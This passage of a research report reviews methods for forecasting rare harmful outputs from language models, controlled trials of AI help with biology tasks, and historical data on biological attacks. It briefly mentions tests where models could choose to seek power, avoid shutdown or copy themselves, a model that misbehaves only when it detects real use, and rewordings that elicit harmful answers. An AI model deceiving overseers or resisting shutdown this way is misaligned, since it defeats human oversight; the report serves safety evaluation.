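Their comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set and calculates the expected maximum from the fit. They call it log-normal because it treats $-\log p$ as lognormally distributed. It extrapolates from typical prompts, while the Gumbel method uses only the ten highest scores.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, log-normal method |
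|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50, and an error of 0.8 means it was wrong by a factor of about six. The behaviour-frequency forecasts used the probability of a key term in the harmful sentence, given the words before it, instead of the probability of the whole sentence.

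A factor of 50 is a large error, although many of the probabilities were so small that it made no practical difference. Overall, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000. The Gumbel method was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. For the aggregate risk, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, so the true risk could easily be one in 50 when the forecast is one in 1,000.

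Much of the error came from which prompts happened to be in the test set. When Jones and colleagues averaged behaviour-frequency forecasts over many random test sets of the same size, the error fell from 0.8 to 0.4. Larger test sets also helped. With 1,000 prompts, the average error for the worst query was between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the length of the forecast.

They also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counting the share that contained a key term. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.5), against 0.47 (a factor of about 3) for assuming that no prompt in the larger set would be worse than the worst test prompt. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test set but above 50% in the larger one, the method predicted the rise above 50% in 75% of cases.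 However, these forecasts reached at most 10,000 prompts, and many of the probabilities were already high enough to measure by sampling.

The method also did fairly well outside misuse. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of background instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's average error for the worst query was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When they combined answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

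These results make the Gumbel method a reasonable way to get a rough estimate one or two orders of magnitude beyond the size of a test. Going from a million test prompts to a billion real ones is a thousandfold increase, and the paper's longest steps are at least that large. But nobody has checked a forecast for a billion prompts, because it would take a billion measurements.

### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

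Another approach is to estimate a small probability directly, using a method that needs far fewer samples than ordinary testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares two such methods.

Importance sampling replaces the ordinary inputs with ones that cause the rare output more often, and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under the original distribution and $q(x)$ its probability under the new one, then

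$$P(\text{rare output}) = \text{average over } q \text{ of } \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \times \mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes the output}]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the input causes the output and 0 if not. Suppose the new distribution produces the output one time in ten, and each input that does so is 100,000 times more common in it than in the original. The estimate is then 1/10 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to get it. The difficulty is finding such inputs. If the search misses them, the estimate is zero.

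Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output without needing an input that causes it. Researchers run the model on ordinary inputs and record its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally on the way to its answer. They then fit a distribution to the activations and calculate how often that distribution would lead to the rare output. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated and may be false.

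Their setting was much simpler than a chatbot. They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and the "behaviour" was a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The inputs came from eight exactly specified distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently. This let them find the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have missed the target token.

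| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, changing each token separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, allowing tokens to interact | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombining parts | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Activation extrapolation, fitting a normal curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation at every model size. On the four-layer model, the best version of importance sampling was typically wrong by a factor of about five, compared with nine for the best activation extrapolation and 14 for a constant guess. These factors are calculated from the average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Importance sampling also did better on Wu and Hilton's main measure, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

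In that comparison, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which would not be available in practice. They did this because importance sampling often returned zero, which their measure cannot handle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison without this adjustment and adds a new activation-based method. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the new method came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, activation extrapolation beat the new method because it tends to overestimate. No method was best for every purpose, though someone assessing a catastrophic risk might prefer one that tends to overestimate.

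Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation even though it performed worse in their tests, because estimating how often an output occurs can be easy even when finding an input that causes it is practically impossible. Cryptographic hash functions, whose outputs look random, are an example. A model that misbehaves only when it detects that it is in real use could pose a similar problem, and ARC's *Low probability estimation in language models* gives such deception as one reason for the research.

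Neither approach can yet estimate misuse risk by itself. Both need access to the model's internals, which developers have but outside evaluators often lack. They also need a distribution of inputs, and nobody can specify the distribution of prompts that malicious users will send.

### Estimating the risk of a single prompt

Importance sampling is already more practical for the narrower question of how often a given prompt gets a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing why a single answer is a poor guide. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models with public weights. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant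 of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Angell and colleagues altered each model so that it complied more often, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the answers to match the original. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling, and they could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. Such estimates could be better inputs for the Gumbel method, because a forecaster would no longer have to rely on the probability of one fixed sentence.

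They also found that rewording a request often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt to get around safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability was about five in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the most successful rewording. If a test set contains only one wording of each request, its highest elicitation probability may therefore be far below what users would find by accident.

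Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This test was easy because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both groups.

### When the tail changes

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) provides the most detailed check on the Gumbel method. It traces the method's errors to their sources and finds that some raise the forecast while others lower it. One error comes from how the fit assigns rarity to scores, and it occurs whatever the model. The highest of 1,000 scores is treated as a one-in-1,001 score, but on a logarithmic scale its true rarity is, on average, greater. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, which tends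 to make forecasts from ten points too high. A curved tail can make the forecast either too high or too low.

They tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of conversations, forecasting the highest probability that any prompt would make a model begin its answer with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes they tried. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The test was harsh because the forecasts used only 44 prompts, fewer than any in the main experiments by Jones and colleagues. In a separate analysis with test sets of 5,000 prompts, forecasts for four out of five other measurements were too high on average. For one of these, which was closely related to the offensive-word measure, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts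 but too high with 5,000. Because the errors go in both directions, a developer can't fix the method by adding the same safety margin every time.

A separate group of dangerous prompts causes a worse problem. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses a technique that works much better than anything else. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 prompts after release would contain about ten. The line would then describe only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast could be far too low even if it fitted them perfectly. More generally, if a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts belongs to the dangerous group, the chance that it is absent from $m$ test prompts but present among $n$ later ones is

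$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right]$$

Fitting the line differently can't solve this, because the test scores may contain no information about the missing group. Developers can search for dangerous techniques separately and add them to the test, but then they have to estimate how common those techniques will be. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest instead training the model so that the line predicts its worst scores more accurately. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, so a developer would need other tests too.

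The people sending prompts may also change after testing. Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and left the effect of a shift to future work. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest type of attack and the later ones from the other types, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also proved that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap in the tail. A forecast can therefore be wrong even if test traffic broadly resembles real traffic.

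A developer can correct the forecast if it can estimate an upper limit on how much more common dangerous prompts will become after release. If prompts at each high score will be at most 100 times as common as in the test, the developer can use the forecast for 100 times as many prompts. In the worked example, this would raise the worst-query forecast for 10,000 prompts from 1% to about 32%. This correction is simple, but the factor of 100 is hard to defend, especially when a newly published technique could raise it to 10,000.

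The source of the prompts can greatly affect an estimate even when nobody is trying to cause harm. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They moved towards more extreme behaviour in steps, which let them express each small probability as a product of larger ones, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

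Adaptive users also break extreme value theory's assumption that each prompt is independent of the previous ones, because they revise prompts that fail and repeat or share ones that work. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use and updating the forecast as prompts arrive. This would probably catch a gradual change, but it would give little warning of a technique that works as soon as someone discovers it.

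### Harmful answers and useful answers

All these forecasts concern what a model writes, and a harmful answer can be wrong, incomplete or too vague to act on. The sentences that Jones and colleagues used each contained a single piece of information about a substance, which is far less than a working procedure. Their more realistic measure accepted any answer that contained a key term, so incorrect instructions or a refusal could pass by mentioning the term, while a correct answer that used a synonym would fail. Angell and colleagues counted answers that an automated judge scored at least 0.75 out of 1, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Schwarzer and Niekum's offensive-word measure and Wu and Hilton's target tokens are even less indicative of practical help.

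The number of harmful answers could be much larger than the number that are fully correct. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and each step in a harmful answer has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others. If a forecast predicted 100 harmful answers, only about 12 of them would be fully correct. Those 12 would be less valuable to a user who could not tell which ones they were.

The share of correct answers may vary between prompts, so multiplying every forecast by 12% would not be a safe correction. A prompt that disguises its purpose might avoid refusals but get a vague answer, while a more technical prompt might get fewer but better answers. The prompts most likely to get any harmful answer may not be the ones most likely to get a useful answer, so the two tails could have different slopes. To forecast useful answers, a developer would have to score each prompt by its chance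 of getting a correct and sufficiently complete answer, and fit the line to those scores. For dangerous biology or chemistry, experts would have to check many answers, or the developer would have to show that an automated judge agrees with experts.

Judging answers one at a time can also make a model look less helpful than it is. A user can ask follow-up questions, compare several answers, or report that a step failed and ask why. Ten incomplete answers might together contain everything a person needs.

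## Controlled trials of AI help with biology tasks

The most direct way to test whether a model's answers are useful is to give people a task, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and compare how many in each half succeed. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI might also be more skilled or determined. Results from the biology trials so far range from no measurable effect to a fourfold improvement. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether participants had to produce something in a laboratory or only answer questions on a computer.

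### The 153-person laboratory trial

The largest laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, ran from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks.

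The tasks used harmless materials and imitated steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what result to produce but not how. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick suitable materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

The comparison between the groups is unusually trustworthy for this field. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial started, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers also counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, so dropouts could not make either group look better.

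The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which four people with AI and five people without it achieved. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The intervals come from the original paper.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
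|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | +4 (−9 to +17) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | +14 (−2 to +28) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −3 (−15 to +9) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | +6 (−5 to +18) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +4 (−6 to +13) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 (−10 to +7) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes zero. The clearest sign of an effect was in growing cells, where AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

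This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence. Attendance came after random assignment, so the people who kept attending may differ between the groups. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks. With four independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 19% chance of at least one false positive even if AI has no effect.

Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. More of the AI group than of the control group completed every step except the last one in the DNA task. Using a statistical model, they estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The step results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at all the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. The pattern still suggests that AI helped novices get started, which could matter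 outside a trial because someone who has reached the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually.

### What the result rules out

If AI made no difference, a result at least as favourable to AI as this one would occur about 76% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but they are also compatible with a fairly large one. For a difference between two success rates, an approximate 95% interval is

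$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups. For the core tasks this gives −1.4 ± 7.5 percentage points, or about −9 to +6. The formula is rough when so few people succeed, and the method that Hong and colleagues used gives −9.9 to +6.9.

The trial therefore counts strongly against the rise from 18.8% to 40.4% that its designers had planned for, but it does not rule out a doubling. Going from 6.6% to 13.2% would be a gain of 6.6 points, just inside the interval, and the interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62) includes 2. This trial can't settle a risk estimate that depends on whether AI doubles a novice's chance of success.

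The trial was too small because success was rarer than expected. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power with the usual two-sided test, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

people, where 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

| Rise in success rate | People needed in each group |
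|---|---|
| 18.8% to 40.4% | 66 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI and needs fewer people. Even with that test, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 340 people per group. They had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. Given the success rate they saw, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). Experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study had also expected more people to succeed.

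The table shows that harder tasks require trials with more participants, because fewer people complete them. A realistic trial of a very difficult task, such as a whole attack, is therefore close to impossible. Researchers can instead test easier parts of the attack, where around half of the participants succeed, but they then need a model to estimate uplift on the whole attack from those results.

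Failing to find an effect does not show that AI adds little. To show that, researchers would have to choose the largest gain they could accept and then show that the whole interval lies below it. The trial by Hong and colleagues meets a limit of 15 points but not one of five, because its interval extends to 6.9. If the true success rate were 5% with or without AI, a trial would need about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of keeping the interval below five points.

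Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so a task with many successes can inform the estimate for a task with few. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. For the core sequence, they estimated 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

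That is probably the best single summary of the trial, but Hong and colleagues decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the result depends on how similar the tasks are. The 1.42 is also for one task, so analysts should be careful about applying it to each step of a longer plan. Three steps with a ratio of 1.42 would multiply the overall chance by 2.9, which is above the top of the interval for the core sequence.

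The people who ran the trial interpret it similarly. Active Site is somewhat confident that AI had no large effect, and thinks measuring the actual effect would take a larger sample. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote about its lessons for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He thinks the trial was still very informative, partly because experts had disagreed so much about how well novices would do without AI. The result also led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

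### Why AI did not help more

The AI users sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI users' loss of confidence in AI to the models and not to the difficulty of the work.

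The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, where participants needed help solving a computational problem and choosing materials. AI users made their first request for materials sooner than the internet group did but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that participants' difficulties came only partly from a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 AI users had requested the right materials for the DNA task but only 12 completed it, which suggested that hands-on work was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options, of which only some were right, and their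 notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. By their final attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked.

The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29) instead of 21% (12 out of 56). The true figure for a typical novice may be lower, since people who found a workable plan were perhaps also better in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis gives reason to expect more from newer models. Better written advice would have done little if clumsy technique had caused nearly all the failures, but developers can fix wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models already avoid several of these mistakes. The 2026 models also cope much better with badly written prompts than the mid-2025 models did. This is evidence that the advice has improved, but finding out how much more often people succeed with it would take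 another laboratory trial.

How well people used the models is harder to judge. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more did not do detectably better at growing cells. For heavier use, the estimated odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are consistent with a substantial benefit or none.

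### Tasks on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect in a trial without laboratory work. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy 4.16-fold (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

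The ratio makes the novices look more capable than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts average accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. That is a gain of 12 percentage points, and the AI users still got most answers wrong. (Dividing these rounded averages gives 3.4. The published 4.16 comes from a statistical model.)

The study was also smaller than its number of questions suggests. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did all the written and multiple-choice problems, which made up six of the eight problem sets. They alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability largely cancel out, but ten people are a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds did the programming problems, typically one each, either with AI or without. Participants knew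 whether they had AI, and most of those doing the written problems earned an hourly wage with no reward for good answers, so people without AI may have given up sooner, which would make AI look more helpful. However, the novices received the key scientific paper at the start of one of the harder problem sets, which probably made AI less useful there.

Even with these weaknesses, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the laboratory trial. The lowest plausible ratio in the computer study (2.63) is about the same as the highest plausible ratio in the laboratory trial (2.62). Participants in the computer study succeeded by submitting a correct answer, while those in the laboratory trial had to produce a physical sample that passed a test, often after days of work in which any mistake could ruin it.

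A similar gap exists between laboratory results and benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that models answer on their own. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and the novices in the laboratory trial had access to o3 and other models. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overestimate the help novices get because experts write the questions. Experts know which details matter and use the right terms, while a novice may describe the problem badly, miss an error in the answer and not know what to ask next.

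METR's article points out that developers can no longer use low benchmark scores to argue that a model is safe, because models now beat experts on most of these tests. Low scores were an easy way to rule out risk, since a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to turn a novice into one. High scores, however, don't show that a model is dangerous.

Newer benchmarks are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, with intervals from roughly 33% to 49%. One-sentence hints improved the choices, which suggests that the models had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so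 an agent could lose points for a different but reasonable choice.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

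### Small trials and developers' own trials

Before these two studies, most evidence came from trials in which people wrote plans. In RAND's 2024 study, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, small teams wrote plans for a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists the study as having 15 teams and finding no significant difference in plan quality (p = 0.64). Refusals hindered some teams because they used public versions of the models. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old.

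OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 the same year, with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with AI scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with AI scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they are weak evidence that people who already know some biology get more out of AI.

In 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a laboratory pilot with five novices using AI and five without. The AI group tended to do better, but a trial this small can show almost nothing about success rates. A standard two-sided test would find a significant benefit from AI only if all five AI users succeeded and at most one of the others did, or if four AI users succeeded and none of the others did. The pilot was more useful for working out how to run a laboratory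 trial.

AI companies also run their own trials before releasing models. Anthropic has published several, with quite different designs:

| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant uplift |
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | 8 people | No evidence of uplift |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, 2025 | Small groups planning on paper | Scores 1.70 and 2.53 times the internet-only group's |
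| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 33 biologists with PhDs | Average score 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

The gain in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is statistically significant and amounts to a ratio of about 1.7. Anthropic reported a higher ratio, 1.97, for experts using an earlier model, but differences between the trials make it unwise to infer a trend. None of the 2026 plans was fully viable. A plan can earn most of the available points and still contain one mistake that would make it fail, so a higher average score may do little to raise the chance of success until the last serious errors disappear. After that, a small further rise in score could have a large effect.

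Ratios from small groups are also very imprecise. Suppose ten people without AI average 25 points, ten with AI average 50, and individual scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 20 points. The ratio is 2, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.6. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* classifies the ratios for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 as descriptive, meaning they came without a formal statistical test. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

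Such results can still be a good reason for caution. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 contributed to the company's decision to release that model with stricter safeguards, although the trial did not prove that they were necessary. Adding safeguards without proof seems sensible when a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary precaution. But because a company may add safeguards for this reason, its decision to do so is not evidence of a particular amount of uplift.

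Because study designs vary so much, the word "uplift" can hide what a study measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity being estimated. Hong and colleagues estimated a difference in the chance of completing physical tasks, Zhang and colleagues estimated a ratio of accuracies, and Anthropic estimated a ratio of points in its planning trials. Averaging these figures would be a mistake, and only Hong and colleagues' figure is similar in kind to the success probability that a risk model needs.

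### How a real attempt would differ

Even the laboratory trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to combine them into one project. They warn against concluding that their participants could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone. Anterola and colleagues find that most tests across the field concern the stages where information is the main obstacle, and that there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with the later physical stages.

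Real attackers would also differ from paid volunteers. The participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and they could not do research outside their sessions or ask anyone for advice. Someone determined to cause harm might work for years, spend money on training and recruit help. This would raise the chance of success with or without AI, so its effect on uplift is unclear. With more time, the internet group might have caught up in the cell-growing task, but the AI users might have turned their lead in the early steps of the harder tasks into finished work.

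A trial also estimates an average effect, while the risk may come from a few unusual people. If one person in 100 is of a particular type, there is a 46% chance that a group of 77 includes none of them. If AI greatly helped such people but nobody else, the average would barely change. Hong and colleagues looked for subgroups that benefited more, such as people with more biology experience or more practice with language models, and found none. But all their participants were novices, and a trial with too little power to detect the overall effect has even less power to detect differences between subgroups.

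The greatest gap in the evidence is that none of the large trials put experienced biologists in a laboratory with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts also start closer to success, so a smaller improvement could be enough to make them dangerous. The planning trials with experts offer some support for this. Righetti thinks researchers should start piloting laboratory trials with experts now. These will be harder to run, because teams of experts are hard to recruit, success at new research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

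AI models change faster than laboratory trials can test them. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the laboratory trial lasted eight weeks and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and participants could use only two of them, for the last few weeks. People are also getting more practice with AI, and companies are building tools that need less skill. Hong and colleagues therefore say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

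In his METR article, Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, not tied to any particular release, and using benchmarks to judge the models released in between. The trials would also show how far the benchmarks could be trusted. He considers the cost manageable, since the 153-person trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark, and letting participants use an additional model adds little to the cost. Finding experienced staff is harder than finding the money. He also wants companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because developing good ones takes months.

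This schedule would work only if a company can still reduce the risk after a trial finds strong uplift. When a model runs on the company's own computers, it can do so by tightening its safeguards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely. Open weights can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, so for those models the evidence would have to come before release.

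## What past attacks and observed misuse reveal

Evidence about how many people will try to cause a catastrophe comes from past attacks and, more recently, from what AI companies have seen their users do. Trials can't provide it, because they measure only what volunteers manage to do with AI. No terrorist group or lone attacker is known to have killed thousands of people with a biological weapon, which puts a loose upper limit on the risk from such attackers.

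### The record of attempts

*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes a University of Maryland database of attempts by groups and individuals, mostly with ideological motives, to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 got as far as an attack or attempted attack. Only 28 of the 284 involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing and can't spread from person to person. The 284 attacks and attempts killed at least 546 people.

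Biological attacks may have been so rare for several reasons, which have different implications for AI. One possible reason is that such attacks are difficult. A study at Sandia National Laboratories by Salerno, Vogel and colleagues found that non-state attackers concentrated on the agents that were easiest to get. Binder concludes that the people in the Maryland data generally lack biological or chemical skills, although education data are missing for 393 of the 541 known individuals. Failures can also be hard to interpret. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to use biological agents without success, and experts are not sure why, according to an EBSCO reference article.

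Another explanation is that hardly anyone wants to carry out a biological or chemical attack. Righetti assumes that, even among people with the necessary skills, fewer than one in a million would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. People who want to kill also have easier options. In the Maryland data, plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots, 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. That could reflect a lack of interest in biological and chemical weapons as such, but some of these plotters may have given up because the work proved too hard.

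Police and intelligence services also stop some plots. More than half of the 593 events never became attacks, and Binder finds that the number of abandoned and interrupted plots seems to rise and fall with enforcement.

The database relies entirely on open sources, so it misses attempts that never become public. These sources are much better in some countries than in others. It lists 24 events in China over 35 years, and 22 of them come from a single year in which the government reported the actions of one group. Under-reporting is more likely to hide failed attempts than a catastrophe, though investigators could mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one.

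### Bounds from years without an event

If no group or individual has carried out a catastrophic biological attack in 50 comparable years, then by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the annual probability is about 3/50, or 6%. Most experts think the true rate is far lower. For one type of attack, an epidemic started by an individual or very small group, Righetti estimates a probability of 0.15% a year without further help from AI. The median estimate of his 11 reviewers was 0.1%.

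Fifty years without an attack is weak evidence of whether such estimates are right. The chance of seeing no attack in that time would be 93% if the true rate were 0.15% a year, and 61% if it were 1%. The record is only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower rate, so it does little to distinguish the two, even though the difference could decide whether a risk is acceptable. It would take about 2,000 years without an attack to bring the upper bound down to 0.15%.

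The bound also depends on which years and events an analyst counts.

| Years counted | Qualifying events | 95% upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 35 | 0 | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 4 | 0 | 53% |

Looking back 100 years instead of 50 halves the bound, but only if the 1920s are a fair guide to the 2020s and the count excludes attacks by states, such as Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Changing the definition of an event can matter as much. The last 50 years contain no biological attack that killed at least 1,000 people, but lowering the threshold to five deaths adds at least one event, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed exactly five.

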